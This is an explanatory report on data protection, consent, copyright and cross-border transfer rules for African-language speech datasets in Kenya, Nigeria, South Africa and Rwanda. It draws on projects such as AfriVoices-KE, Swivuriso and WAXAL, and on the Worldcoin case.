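# Data Protection, Cross-Border Transfer and Sharing Rules for African Language Data in AI Development

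## What is a multi-country language dataset project, and which laws does it meet?

A language dataset is a collection of recordings, transcripts, translations or texts that a team assembles to build or test language technology, which is software that transcribes speech, translates, or reads text aloud. Universities, small companies and non-profits make many of the datasets for African languages. They pay people or ask volunteers to speak, translate and transcribe, and they gather existing text. A contributor is anyone who supplies speech, text, translation or annotation.

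A language dataset project is multi-country when its contributors, partners, servers or users are in more than one country. Countries have different data protection acts, copyright acts and research rules, and the project adds its own contracts and licences. A one-minute speech recording from Kisumu, Kenya, can come under Kenyan law because the speaker lives there, under a second country's law because a partner or server is there, and under a licence wherever someone downloads it.

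Developers want this data because the web, where they find most of their training text, holds so little of it. *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), from the University of Pretoria research lab Data Science for Social Impact, reports that African-language pages make up 0.057% of Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages that AI builders commonly start from, although Africa has more than 2,000 languages. Some of the missing text exists but is mislabelled. For example, when an automatic tool marks a Hausa page as Arabic, people looking for Hausa don't find it. But even all the open African text the lab collected comes to only 18.6 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), which is under one percent of what a general-purpose model trains on.

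New recordings can improve speech recognition immediately. In *Swivuriso*, Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on Setswana and measured a word error rate of 223%. The rate can exceed 100% because words the model inserts that nobody said also count as errors. After they trained Whisper on their own recordings, the rate fell to 13%.

### Current projects and their funders

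African Next Voices recorded 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages across Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, according to Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025). Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* puts the Gates Foundation's grant for the project at $2.2 million. Meta also gave money. Swivuriso is the South African part of the project, and *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes the Kenyan part. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes the contents of a larger collection of the same name, from Google and five African partners. IT-Online reported that Google paid for the work.

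| Dataset | Speech | Languages | Speakers | Funder | Public host | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriVoices-KE | about 3,000 hours | 5, recorded in Kenya | 4,677 | Gates Foundation | Hugging Face | Wanzare and colleagues |
| Swivuriso | about 3,000 hours | 7, recorded in South Africa | 2,353 | Gates Foundation, Meta | Hugging Face, GitHub, Zenodo | Marivate and colleagues |
| WAXAL | over 14,100 hours, about a sixth of it transcribed | 27, with partners in Uganda, Ghana, Rwanda and elsewhere | 5,021 in the transcribed part | Google | Hugging Face | Diack and colleagues |

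More funding is coming for African language projects. The Gates Foundation committed $4,998,785 over 40 months to the Masakhane Research Foundation, a network of African language researchers with an office in Kilifi, Kenya, according to the grant record, *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025). LINGUA Africa, a funding call led by the Masakhane African Languages Hub, closed in June 2026 and drew over 800 applications, according to the Hub. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists the 26 winners, whose projects cover more than 50 languages in 47 countries. In September 2026, sixty organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Senegal's digital ministry, set a five-year goal of making AI usable for 3.4 billion people whose languages today's models serve badly. Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) records their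 promises to share data under open licences and to protect privacy, consent and data sovereignty, and much of the legal difficulty lies in keeping both promises.

These projects cross borders partly because many languages are spoken in more than one country. Wanzare and colleagues recorded Dholuo and Maasai in Kenya, but both also have speakers in northern Tanzania, and more than 25 million people speak Somali across the Horn of Africa. Recruitment can reach further, and for *The Thiomi Dataset*, Mutisya, Mugane and colleagues (2026) recruited some of the contributors to their ten-language corpus through diaspora networks.

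Partners also work across borders. *African languages for AI* (Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare, 2025) explains that Data Science Nigeria's share of African Next Voices includes Bambara data, which the Malian organisation RobotsMali helped to collect. Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan company, led the recording of nine WAXAL languages, none of which is Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. Five of the 26 LINGUA Africa winners are led by organisations outside Africa, in the United States, France or the United Arab Emirates.

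LINGUA Africa offers grants of $50,000 to $250,000, plus up to $400,000 in credits for Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026). A grantee that uses the credits to store recordings gives the files to an American company, and also sends them abroad unless it can choose servers in its own country.

### Four sources of constraint

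Okorie and Marivate (2024), in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright*, give the example of a database of donated voices. Copyright may protect the database, while some of its contents are personal information covered by privacy law. With research approval and the project's own contracts, four sets of rules apply to the same files.

Data protection law is meant to protect the person in the recording. It applies when a project handles personal data, meaning information about someone who is identified or could be, directly or indirectly. A recording of an unnamed speaker can count as personal data.

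Copyright protects whoever wrote, broadcast or compiled the material. Okorie and Marivate report that when researchers asked South Africa's public broadcaster for local-language data, it required a licensing deal first because models trained on the data could make money.

Research approval comes from an ethics board at the host institution and, in some countries, a national body. The AfriVoices-KE team obtained an institutional approval and a national research permit.

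Contracts and licences bind the people who accept them. In a dataset project, these include the grant agreement, the cloud service's terms, the transcriber's contract and the open licence on the finished dataset. An open licence is a standard public permission to use, change and share a work. All three datasets in the table carry CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse the material, including for profit, if they give credit.

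Permission under one of these four headings does not carry over to the others. A farmer who agrees to have her voice recorded cannot license the newspaper sentence she reads aloud. A CC BY licence grants only the rights that the dataset's owner holds, which do not include the speaker's privacy rights. Teams that rely on consent or an open licence alone have usually dealt with only one of the four.

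### Controllers, processors and transfers

Data protection acts assign duties by role. The controller is the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. The usual example of a processor is a cloud host that only stores recordings, and another is a firm that transcribes them to the project's guidelines. If that firm uses the recordings to improve its own product, it becomes a controller for that use because it is deciding the purpose itself.

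Pooling data makes it harder to tell which partners are controllers and which are processors. Maseno University's *The African Next Voices Workshop* lists how the Kenyan institutions divided the work: Maseno took Dholuo and Somali, United States International University took Maasai, Kabarak University took Kalenjin, and Dedan Kimathi University shared Kikuyu with a research institute. The other institutions look like processors if they only carried out Maseno's decisions, and they are all joint controllers if they decided together. They built one app and published one dataset, which suggests joint decisions, but a written agreement between the partners would be much better evidence.

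Parties can divide ownership of a dataset by contract as they like, but the legal test for a controller is who makes the decisions about the data. Diack and colleagues write that Google's partners kept full ownership of what they collected, while Google gave technical guidance and released the collection under its own name on Hugging Face, an American platform for datasets and models. So as far as the recordings are personal data, Google looks like a controller, at least for their release.

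A data protection authority is the public body that supervises and enforces a country's data protection law. A project that records in four countries may have to deal with four authorities.

A cross-border transfer means sending personal data to a recipient in another country or making it available to one there. If a transcriber in Nairobi logs in to listen to recordings stored on a server in Lagos, the recordings have been transferred to Kenya, even though nobody sent a file. National laws set conditions for such transfers, and some require a project to keep certain data within the country.

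### The stages of a project

Data protection law, research approval rules and contract law apply to a project from recruitment, before it records any speech. To recruit and pay people, a project collects names, phone numbers and identity documents. This personal data can be more revealing than the speech recorded later. Wanzare and colleagues report that many AfriVoices-KE participants were uneasy about giving their ID and phone numbers, and that the team relied on respected local figures to win their trust. Swivuriso required an ID check and a facial check to keep out fraudulent applicants, and had contributors sign formal consent contracts.

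Recording adds each speaker's voice and profile to the data. The AfriVoices-KE app had fields for age, gender, dialect, education, county and constituency. About three quarters of the speech in the dataset is spontaneous, so speakers may mention a neighbour, an illness or an employer. Diack and colleagues acknowledge a small risk of unintended content in WAXAL for the same reason, and rely on manual checks to catch it.

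Copyright law also applies when contributors read from a script, because the script is a written work. Swivuriso took its sentences from a farming magazine, a government newspaper, Wikipedia, a lexical database and translated manuals for goat keepers. AfriVoices-KE commissioned much of its own material, paying 10 Kenyan shillings (about 8 US cents) for each sentence translated or written. Commissioning sentences costs more at the start but leaves fewer outside owners to ask for permission, provided that the writers' contracts give the project the rights.

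The handling of Swivuriso's source texts also shows how early a foreign company can become involved in a dataset project. The team translated the texts into English, sorted them by theme with OpenAI's GPT-4, and flagged or removed personal details as the final step. The order may matter little here because the texts came from publicly available sources. A project that followed the same order with transcripts of private conversations would send personal data to a foreign processor before removing any names.

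Transcription gives more people access to the recordings. AfriVoices-KE paid transcribers 5,000 shillings an hour and had separate checkers review their work. Both groups need the audio, so both need to be bound by a duty of confidence and given clear instructions. A transcript or translation may also have its own copyright, so the project needs the worker's agreement to publish it.

At the storage stage, the main questions are security, the contract with the cloud host and the location of the servers. Both African Next Voices teams gave each speaker a code and kept personal details apart from the audio. This makes the recordings pseudonymised data, which means someone with further information can still work out who is speaking. Keeping the details separate lowers the risk of a leak, but data protection law still applies to the files.

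Each partner in a consortium is legally a separate recipient of the data, even if they all work under one name, and sharing data with a partner in another country is a cross-border transfer. The partners need a contract that states who decides what, who answers contributors' complaints, and what each partner may keep when the grant ends.

Publishing a dataset makes it available worldwide and is very hard to reverse, because deleting it from the host does not remove copies that others have already downloaded. Data protection law, copyright and the licence all apply at this point. Projects have tried to limit the effects of publication. Users of AfriVoices-KE must fill in a request form and may not use the data for surveillance, discrimination or exploitation. Swivuriso carries a statement against voice cloning, but Marivate and colleagues themselves note that CC BY 4.0 forbids additional legal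 restrictions, so it is unclear whether such statements are binding.

Model training comes last, and the people who do it may never have met a contributor. *WaxalNet* (2026), a project to adapt speech recognition to 19 African languages, followed the WAXAL paper by four months. It used computing power from LyngualLabs and Open Token, neither of which is among WAXAL's collecting partners. Training involves copying, so it falls under copyright law, and it is also a new use of any personal data in the files, by a new controller. WAXAL's contributors agreed to release for research under a permissive licence. The licence that Google and its partners then chose also permits commercial training, which speakers who heard the word "research" may not have expected.

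### A four-country example

An invented project includes all these stages. A university in Nairobi coordinates the collection of Dholuo speech in Kenya, Hausa in Nigeria, Kinyarwanda in Rwanda and isiZulu in South Africa. The university recruits 250 adults in Kenya, and a local partner in each of the other three countries recruits 250 there. Each contributor spends about an hour using a phone app to describe pictures and read sentences from local newspapers, all about farming and health. Contributors give a name, phone number and ID number for payment, and an age band, gender and dialect for the dataset. The app sends everything to a commercial cloud outside the four countries, and transcribers in all four log in to it to work. A foreign foundation funds the project on condition that the team releases the dataset under CC BY 4.0. The university also plans to train a speech recogniser on the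 dataset and publish the model.

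## When are voice recordings and text personal data?

Data protection law covers only personal data, so a team needs to work out whether each kind of file it holds counts. The four countries in the example project start from almost the same definition. In section 2 of Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (2019), personal data is "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if they can be identified, directly or indirectly, from a name, ID number or location, or from something about their physical, cultural or social identity. Section 65 of Nigeria's *Data Protection Act* (2023) and article 3 of Rwanda's *Law relating to the protection of personal data and privacy* (2021) have very similar wording.

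Section 1 of South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act* (2013) lists many examples of personal information, including a person's language, age, opinions and biometric information. The Act covers only living people, so it doesn't cover a recording of an elder who has since died. Rwanda's law, by contrast, gives people the right to name an heir to their personal data (article 25).

### The parts of a dataset

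Raw audio is personal data in nearly every case. A voice is a physical characteristic that relatives and colleagues can recognise, and software can compare it with other recordings. How a project recruits speakers affects how easily people can recognise them. *NaijaS2ST* (Maltais, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes an open speech translation dataset whose coordinators found speakers in their own cities, mostly through their university, their community, or family and close friends. Only 72 people, 25 of them men, read the Hausa sentences, and all of them recorded in Kano. Someone from the coordinator's department who downloads the files has a fair chance of recognising a voice.

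The words in a transcript may identify the speaker even without the voice, especially if the speech was spontaneous. Wanzare and colleagues report that AfriVoices-KE contains about 160 hours of spontaneous speech on healthcare and 157 hours on financial transactions. Much of this will be general talk, but some will be about the speaker's own clinic or debts. If a speaker mentions a neighbour, the transcript also contains the neighbour's personal data.

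Translated and scripted sentences, such as "The goat has stopped eating", are often not personal data because they aren't about a real person. But the record of who translated a sentence, and for how much, is personal data about the translator. News text needs more care because it names real people. Maltais and colleagues took 1,000 English sentences from the Voice of America website partly to test how well systems pronounce names. Names can also remain after automatic filtering. Swivuriso's scripts were filtered, but one of the sentences that Marivate and colleagues print as an example of a recognition error names a well-known South African entertainer.

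Scraped social media posts are personal data if anyone can trace the author. All four laws list online identifiers, which include usernames. Deleting the username often doesn't hide the author, because anyone can paste the text into a search engine and find the original post. Posts can be personal data even if the author made them public. Section 28 of Kenya's Act permits a controller to collect data indirectly when the person has deliberately made it public, which would be unnecessary if public posts were not personal data.

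Age, gender and location labels are personal data as long as they are attached to an identifiable speaker. They usually aren't personal data in a table of totals, unless a total is very small.

Payment records and consent forms identify people directly. Recruitment files, such as those from Swivuriso's face checks, may be the most sensitive data a team holds, though few would think of them as part of the dataset. A spoken consent that opens with the contributor's name is also a risk, because anyone who obtains it can compare the named voice with the coded recordings.

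### Is a voice recording biometric data?

Stricter conditions apply to sensitive personal data, which usually includes biometric data. The four laws below are all in force, but they differ in what they count as biometric.

| Law | In force since | Key words | Names voice recognition? | When is biometric data sensitive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, s. 2 | November 2019 | "resulting from specific technical processing" | Yes | Always |
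| Nigeria, s. 65 | June 2023 | "allow or confirm the unique identification of that individual" | Yes | When the purpose is to identify someone uniquely |
| South Africa, ss. 1 and 26 | July 2020 for most duties | "a technique of personal identification" | Yes | Always |
| Rwanda, art. 3 | October 2021 | "genetic or biometric information", with no definition | No | Always |

"Voice recognition" can mean software that identifies who is speaking or, in everyday use, software that works out what they said. Language datasets mostly serve the second purpose.

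On a broad reading, any voice recording is biometric data, because a voice is distinctive and software can identify the speaker from it. On a narrower reading, a recording becomes biometric only when someone processes it to identify the speaker, usually by extracting features from the audio and storing them as a template, a set of numbers that software can compare with a new sample.

The narrow reading fits the South African text best, since a stored file is not a technique of identification. It also fits the Nigerian Act, because the definition requires specific technical processing, which raw audio has not undergone even if it does "allow" identification. The data is also sensitive only if the purpose is to identify a person uniquely, and a team that trains a speech recogniser has no such purpose.

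The question is harder to answer in Kenya because the statutory definition of biometric data does not require that the processing identify anyone, and it includes blood typing, which doctors mostly do for other reasons. *Guidance Notes on Biometric Data* (2025), from Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), leans in several places towards the broad reading, under which data can be biometric even if it is not used to identify anyone. Its definition of "biometric" includes "voice waves", and its examples of biometric features in consumer products include voice assistants. In one worked example, researchers who take blood samples to study malaria and blood groups need consent to process biometric data, even though they have no interest in identifying anybody. Researchers who record speech to study speech are in much the same position.

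The narrow reading also has some support in Kenya. ODPC also describes biometric data as data "enabling or confirming someone's unique identification" and says recognition systems work in four stages, which are capture, feature extraction, template and comparison. A plain recording involves only the first of these stages. Regulation 6 of Kenya's *Data Protection (General) Regulations* lists voice recognition with facial recognition as a "biometric technology", which suggests that voice recognition there refers to a tool for telling people apart.

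The narrow reading is the better interpretation in Nigeria and South Africa. In Kenya, a team would be unwise to rely on it against the regulator's guidance, and Rwanda has no definition to rely on. The dispute matters less in Kenya than it first appears, because the Kenyan list of sensitive data also includes a person's sex, marital status, property details and the names of close family. A speaker profile with a gender field therefore contains sensitive data there, even if the voice recording itself is not sensitive.

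Checking a contributor's face at sign-up counts as biometric processing on either reading, as does using software to compare voices and catch one person recording under several accounts. AfriVoices-KE banned proxy recordings, where someone else speaks in the contributor's place, and had human validators review the clips. If a team automates that check with voice templates, it creates new biometric data.

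### Language labels and ethnic origin

None of the four laws lists language as sensitive. South Africa's law gives it as an example of ordinary personal information, separately from ethnic origin, and Kenya's definition of profiling also mentions the two separately. A lawyer could therefore argue that a language label is not ethnic data.

The argument is weak where a language label lets people infer a speaker's ethnic origin. In Kenya, data is sensitive if it reveals a person's "ethnic social origin", and many Kenyan languages share a name with the people who speak them. Wanzare and colleagues call Kikuyu speakers the country's largest "ethnic language community". Their dialect labels can identify even narrower groups. Nandi and Kipsigis are the names of communities within the Kalenjin, and the Samburu, whose speech the dataset lists as a dialect of Maasai, are widely regarded as a separate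 people.

Nigeria and section 26 of the South African Act both list race or ethnic origin as sensitive. Rwanda lists race and social origin but not ethnic origin. This omission matters less because nearly everyone in Rwanda speaks Kinyarwanda, so labelling a recording as Kinyarwanda reveals little about the speaker's ethnic origin. The same label could reveal a great deal about a speaker recorded in eastern Congo.

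How much a language label reveals therefore depends on who else speaks the language. Nigerian Pidgin has 121 million speakers from many ethnic groups. Many people speak Hausa as a second language, so "speaks Hausa" is weak evidence of origin, while "mother tongue: Hausa" is stronger. The name of a speaker's village can be even stronger evidence if most of its residents belong to one group or a few families.

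A team can lower the risk by labelling the language of the clip instead of the speaker's mother tongue, and the region instead of the village. For a language that few outsiders learn, such as Maasai, changing the language label lowers the risk very little. Developers need dialect labels to check whether a recogniser works equally well for everyone. The safer course in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa is to keep the labels the project needs and handle them as sensitive data.

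### Names replaced by codes

Wanzare and colleagues describe their coded recordings as anonymised, but under the Kenyan Act the recordings are only pseudonymised. Section 2 reserves "anonymisation" for data from which the person "is no longer identifiable", and the ODPC adds that identifiers must be removed permanently and irreversibly. The ODPC also warns controllers to assess carefully whether they can anonymise biometric data at all.

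South Africa has the most demanding test. To de-identify data, a controller must delete anything that someone could use or link "by a reasonably foreseeable method" to identify the person. Section 6 then exempts the data from the Act only if nobody can re-identify it. The definitions sections of the Nigerian and Rwandan laws define pseudonymisation but not anonymisation. Rwanda makes it an offence to re-identify de-identified data unlawfully (article 57).

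Coded recordings fail these tests because of the voice and labels in the file, as well as the list matching codes to names. The voice and labels would remain even if a team destroyed the list after the last payment, and labels can single out a speaker when a group is small. Swivuriso has 104 Tshivenda speakers, who contributed about 408 clips each on average. Only 296 of their clips come from speakers over 60, probably one or two people, and the dataset also gives their gender. In AfriVoices-KE, Samburu speakers make up 3% of the Maasai data, or about 24 people if the share refers to speakers. Education, employment and age labels could quickly narrow 24 people to one.

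Replacing names with codes is still useful, partly because it keeps transcribers from seeing names they don't need. But a team that describes coded speech as anonymous misinforms contributors and may wrongly conclude that data protection law no longer applies.

### Can software disguise a voice?

Voice anonymisation software replaces the speaker's voice with a different one and is designed to keep the words intact. Researchers test it by simulating an attack, in which a program compares a known recording of a person with a disguised clip and judges whether both come from the same speaker. The usual measure is the equal error rate, which is the program's error rate when it is set to wrongly accept strangers as often as it wrongly rejects true matches. A rate of 50% is no better than guessing, and a low rate means the attack succeeds.

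*The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024) gives reference results for disguising voices in English audiobook recordings. The most protective of its six reference systems hid a good deal of the speakers' identity, raising the equal error rate from about 5% on undisguised speech to about 34%. It also raised a speech recogniser's word error rate from about 1.9% to 4.4%.

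Stronger attackers have since reduced that protection. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025), Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues report that the best entries cut the equal error rate by 25% to 44% compared with the standard attacker. A cut of that size would lower a 34% rate to between 19% and 26%.

Even if a speaker's voice is perfectly disguised, their words can still identify them. In *You Are What You Say*, Gaznepoglu, Leschanowsky and colleagues (2025) tried to identify speakers in the same challenge data using only the text of what they said. The average equal error rate was 35%, and it was as low as 2% for some speakers. The speakers were reading from books, and the subject matter made many of them identifiable. Short scripted prompts shared by many readers should therefore be much safer, but spontaneous accounts of someone's own farm or illness may not be.

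These tests used English, and the error rates could be quite different for Dholuo or isiZulu. Even so, a rough calculation shows how age and gender labels can help identify a voice. With a 5% error rate, comparing one known voice with the 1,195 Dholuo speakers in AfriVoices-KE would produce about 60 false matches, too many to identify anyone. If the attacker knows that the person is a woman over 40, and the Dholuo speakers have the same recorded mix of ages and genders as the whole dataset, only one or two false matches would remain.

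Disguising the voice also makes a dataset less useful for some purposes. A developer building a synthetic Kikuyu voice needs natural voices, and a linguist studying tone or accent needs to know that the software has not altered either. The loss may be acceptable for speech recognition, but a team should measure it in its own language before relying on the English figures.

### EDPS v SRB: personal data for whom?

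On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on coded data in *EDPS v SRB* (case C-413/23 P). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of the commenters' names, and kept the key to the codes. Several commenters complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, agreed with them.

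The Court held that a personal opinion relates to its author, because it expresses that person's thinking. It also held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned, though it remains personal data for the body with the key. The Board still had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them, because the duty to inform people about recipients arises when the controller collects the data, and the Court judged identifiability from the controller's position at that moment.

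Suppose the Nairobi university sends a partner in Kigali coded transcripts of people describing pictures but keeps the key. Under the Court's reasoning, the partner could argue that it holds no personal data. The argument is much weaker for audio, because the partner could compare the voices with named recordings online. It is weaker still for a public release, because the university cannot know what other information each downloader has.

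The ruling can persuade African courts but does not bind them. Courts in Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda have some basis for following it, because their countries' definitions of pseudonymisation closely follow the European one. South African courts have less basis, because the exclusion in section 6 depends on whether the data can be re-identified at all and does not mention who holds it.

### One record, field by field

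The example project has an invented contributor, a woman in western Kenya. She looks at a picture of a maize field and speaks in Dholuo for 48 seconds. She says she has farmed her family's two acres alone since her husband died, names her village, and says her diabetes makes the weeding hard. She also reads aloud a newspaper sentence about maize prices. The table applies the Kenyan definitions to her record.

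| Field | Content | Personal data? | Sensitive in Kenya? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture description, audio | Her voice and story | Yes | Yes, for the content; the voice itself is disputed |
| Transcript and English translation | The same story in text | Yes, since the village and details point to her | Yes: health, marital status and property |
| Newspaper sentence, text only | Maize prices, no names | No | No |
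| Newspaper sentence, audio | Her voice | Yes | Disputed |
| Speaker code | LUO-0147 | Yes, while linked to her | No |
| Language and dialect | Dholuo, southern dialect | Yes, while linked to her | Probably: ethnic origin |
| Age band | 60 or over | Yes, while linked to her | No |
| Gender | Female | Yes, while linked to her | Yes: sex |
| Payment record | Name, phone, ID number, amount | Yes | Not normally |
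| Consent form | Name, signature, "Dholuo speech project" | Yes | Probably: ethnic origin |

She revealed her village, marital status and health in her answer to the prompt, although the project never asked for them. A review of the form's fields alone would therefore have missed them.

In Nigeria or South Africa, the health details and probably the language label would still be sensitive, but her gender, widowhood and land would be ordinary personal data. In Rwanda, her health would be sensitive, and her husband's death would probably count as "family details".

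The team could cut the three revealing remarks from the audio, transcript and translation, and widen the age band. The transcript might then no longer identify her to an outsider who has only the text. The audio would still be personal data, because it would still contain her voice.

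## What makes collecting language data lawful?

Before collecting recordings or text that count as personal data, a team needs a legal ground, which is a reason the law accepts for processing them. One project can use different grounds for different files. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa accept similar grounds, and all the provisions below are in force.

| Rule | Kenya | Nigeria | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
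| Consent | ss. 30(1)(a), 32 | ss. 25(1)(a), 26 | s. 11(1)(a) |
| Contract with the contributor | s. 30(1)(b)(i) | s. 25(1)(b)(i) | s. 11(1)(b) |
| Public task | s. 30(1)(b)(iv)–(vi) | s. 25(1)(b)(iv) | s. 11(1)(e), public bodies only |
| Legitimate interests | s. 30(1)(b)(vii) | s. 25(1)(b)(v) | s. 11(1)(f) |
| Research as a ground | s. 30(1)(b)(viii) | s. 30, sensitive data only, if another law provides for it | ss. 27(1)(d), 35(1)(d), sensitive and children's data only |
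| Sensitive data | ss. 44–47 | s. 30 | ss. 26–33 |
| Children | s. 33 | s. 31 | ss. 34–35 |
| Registration | s. 18 | s. 44 | s. 55, information officer only |
| Impact assessment | s. 31 | s. 28 | Regulation 4 under the Act |

A contract can justify keeping a contributor's phone number, because the team can't send mobile money without it. The contract is a weak ground for publishing the contributor's voice, because the team could pay for the recording without releasing it.

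To rely on legitimate interests, a team must have a genuine purpose, need the data to achieve it, and show that the contributor's interests don't outweigh it. Section 25(2) of Nigeria's Data Protection Act also rules out this basis for uses that the person would not reasonably expect. Someone who reads sentences aloud for a university probably expects researchers to study the recordings, but probably doesn't expect a company to build a synthetic voice from them.

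The public task ground suits state bodies. A public university in Kenya could argue that documenting Dholuo is part of its work, but a private partner or a foreign company would find that harder. Even the public university would have to show that it needs to process identifiable voices for that work.

Consent is usually the best legal ground for collecting the recordings themselves, because the team meets the contributors and can ask them. But contributors must have a real choice. A team that would keep using a recording after the contributor withdrew consent should not tell contributors that it relies on their consent.

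### Stricter grounds for sensitive data

Legitimate interests alone cannot justify processing sensitive data in any of the three countries. Nigeria and South Africa accept consent instead. Kenya's Act is less clear because consent is not among the permitted grounds listed in section 45, which include legal claims and data the person has manifestly made public.

In practice, Kenyan authorities treat consent as sufficient. The ODPC's biometric guidance expects malaria researchers to obtain consent. In the Worldcoin case, described below, the High Court examined whether people had validly consented to iris scans. It would have had no reason to do so if consent could never justify the scans. A Kenyan speaker profile usually contains sensitive data, such as gender, so a team should ask for consent even if it could use the research ground for the rest of the data.

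South Africa lets researchers process sensitive data without consent if the research serves a public interest and needs the data, or if asking for consent would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. In both cases, they must provide sufficient guarantees to protect people's privacy. A project that recruits speakers in person can hardly argue that asking for their consent is too difficult.

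### What the research provisions relax

Section 53 of Kenya's Data Protection Act treats reuse of existing data for research as compatible with the original purpose. It also exempts data processed only for research from the Act, provided the team meets the relevant conditions and its results do not identify anyone. A dataset that companies may use to build products is not only for research, and its recordings can identify the speakers, so a team that plans an open release should assume that the whole Act applies.

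South Africa relaxes particular duties for researchers, who may reuse data collected for another purpose (section 15), keep it for longer (section 14) and in some cases skip the usual notice (section 18). For example, a university could study a radio station's old call-in recordings but could not publish them in identifiable form under section 15. It would still need a legal ground under section 11, adequate security and a way to answer requests from callers. Nigeria has no general exemption for research, so the ordinary grounds and principles apply.

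These provisions mostly help teams that reuse existing data, and are much less useful to projects that record new speakers. Some other countries are stricter with research than with ordinary processing. Munung, Staunton and colleagues (2024), in *Data protection legislation in Africa and pathways for enhancing compliance*, compared laws across the continent and found that research must generally follow the same principles as other processing, with some exceptions. In Senegal, researchers need authorisation from the data protection authority and must send it a protocol covering the data's origin, the analysis and how long they will use the data. Tunisia allows data collected for research to be used only for research, which is hard to combine with a licence that permits commercial use.

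### Valid consent, step by step

The team first has to explain the project. In the Worldcoin judgment, Justice Roselyne Aburili listed what people need to know: what data the project collects and why, how it will use and share the data, what the risks are, and that they can withdraw at any time. Nigeria's section 26 requires clear and simple language. People who cannot read English well are not properly informed if they only get a form in English, so the explanation should be in the contributor's language. Regulation 4 of Kenya's General Regulations allows a spoken, audio or video explanation, which helps people who speak Dholuo but have never learned to read it.

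"Open licence" and "model training" are difficult terms in any language. A plainer explanation could be, "Anyone, including companies, can download your voice recordings, and we cannot get every copy back." The person explaining can then ask the contributor to describe the project in their own words.

Next, the contributor has to agree through a statement or a clear action. Consent can be oral in all three countries. Nigeria's Act explicitly accepts oral consent, and the Kenyan and South African definitions do not require consent to be written. But the controller has to prove that the person consented, so the team should record both the explanation and the answer, and store them separately from the dataset.

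Consent forms need separate choices for publication and commercial use. Regulation 4 requires consent to be specific to each purpose, and section 37 of Kenya's Act requires express consent for commercial use unless another law authorises it. A contributor might be happy to help a university build a speech recogniser but not want strangers to download the recordings. To let people refuse either use and still take part, the project needs somewhere to keep their recordings, such as a restricted research collection. If everyone has to accept a CC BY release to take part, their only choice is whether to take part, even if the form has three boxes.

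A parent or guardian normally has to consent to the use of a child's data. This applies to anyone under 18 in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, but only to those under 16 under article 9 of Rwanda's law. Kenya also requires the processing to protect and advance the child's best interests, which a permanent public release of the child's voice seems unlikely to do. AfriVoices-KE and Swivuriso both start their age bands at 18, which avoids these requirements but leaves developers without children's speech for school software.

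Contributors can withdraw consent under section 32 in Kenya, section 35 in Nigeria and section 11(2) in South Africa. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. The team needs to be able to find the person's recordings, so each contributor should leave with a speaker code and a contact phone number. A team that destroys the list linking names to codes can no longer find the recordings easily. Withdrawal is harder to apply to copies that others have downloaded and to models already trained on the data.

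### Consent and pay in four projects

Published accounts of four projects describe quite different practices. *The African Languages Lab*, whose authors are mostly at American universities, describes a research group and All Voices, the group's app for collecting translations and speech.

| Project | How contributors consented | What they agreed to | Reported pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriVoices-KE | Briefing, then consent in the app before creating a profile | Project terms covering use and storage | KSh 2,000 (about $16) per validated hour |
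| Swivuriso | Signed consent contract | Not itemised | Varied by language, no amounts given |
| NaijaS2ST | Informed consent | "Speech translation research" | $15 per 250 sentences |
| African Languages Lab | Informed consent on All Voices | Dataset creation, model training and open-source distribution, for research | None reported |

*The African Languages Lab* (Wang, Ajibola and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest list of purposes, and its ethics statement is the only one of the four to mention that participants can withdraw at any time. But it describes the purposes as research, which leaves the same doubt about commercial use as WAXAL's consent. Maltais and colleagues report even narrower consent, for speech translation. That would not obviously include training a system to identify speakers, and the team plans to prohibit attempts to re-identify them.

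Wanzare and colleagues describe the fullest explanation to contributors, who were briefed and could ask questions. Contributors then had to accept the project terms to use the app. Under regulation 4, consent is not freely given if it is a non-negotiable part of the terms, so separate choices about publication would have been safer. Marivate and colleagues told Swivuriso contributors not to share personal content. The same instruction could have kept the widow's village and diabetes out of the example in the previous section.

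The two projects that published recording rates paid about the same. Based on the dataset's totals, 250 NaijaS2ST sentences make roughly an hour of audio. But AfriVoices-KE's pilot figures suggest that contributors reading sentences had to record two to three hours of raw audio to produce one validated hour, which would lower their pay to about KSh 700 to 875 per hour recorded.

### The Worldcoin case

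The main Kenyan ruling on paying for personal data is the High Court's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). Worldcoin scanned people's irises with a device called the Orb to create a digital identity, and gave them cryptocurrency in return. The organisations that brought the case valued the reward at about KSh 7,000, or $50.

The ODPC discovered in March 2022 that two companies, Tools for Humanity in the United States and its German counterpart, were collecting sensitive data without being registered. In June it told them to restrict processing until they gave a lawful basis or 60 days passed. In September their lawyers replied that they would go ahead. Both later registered, but other companies in the project did not.

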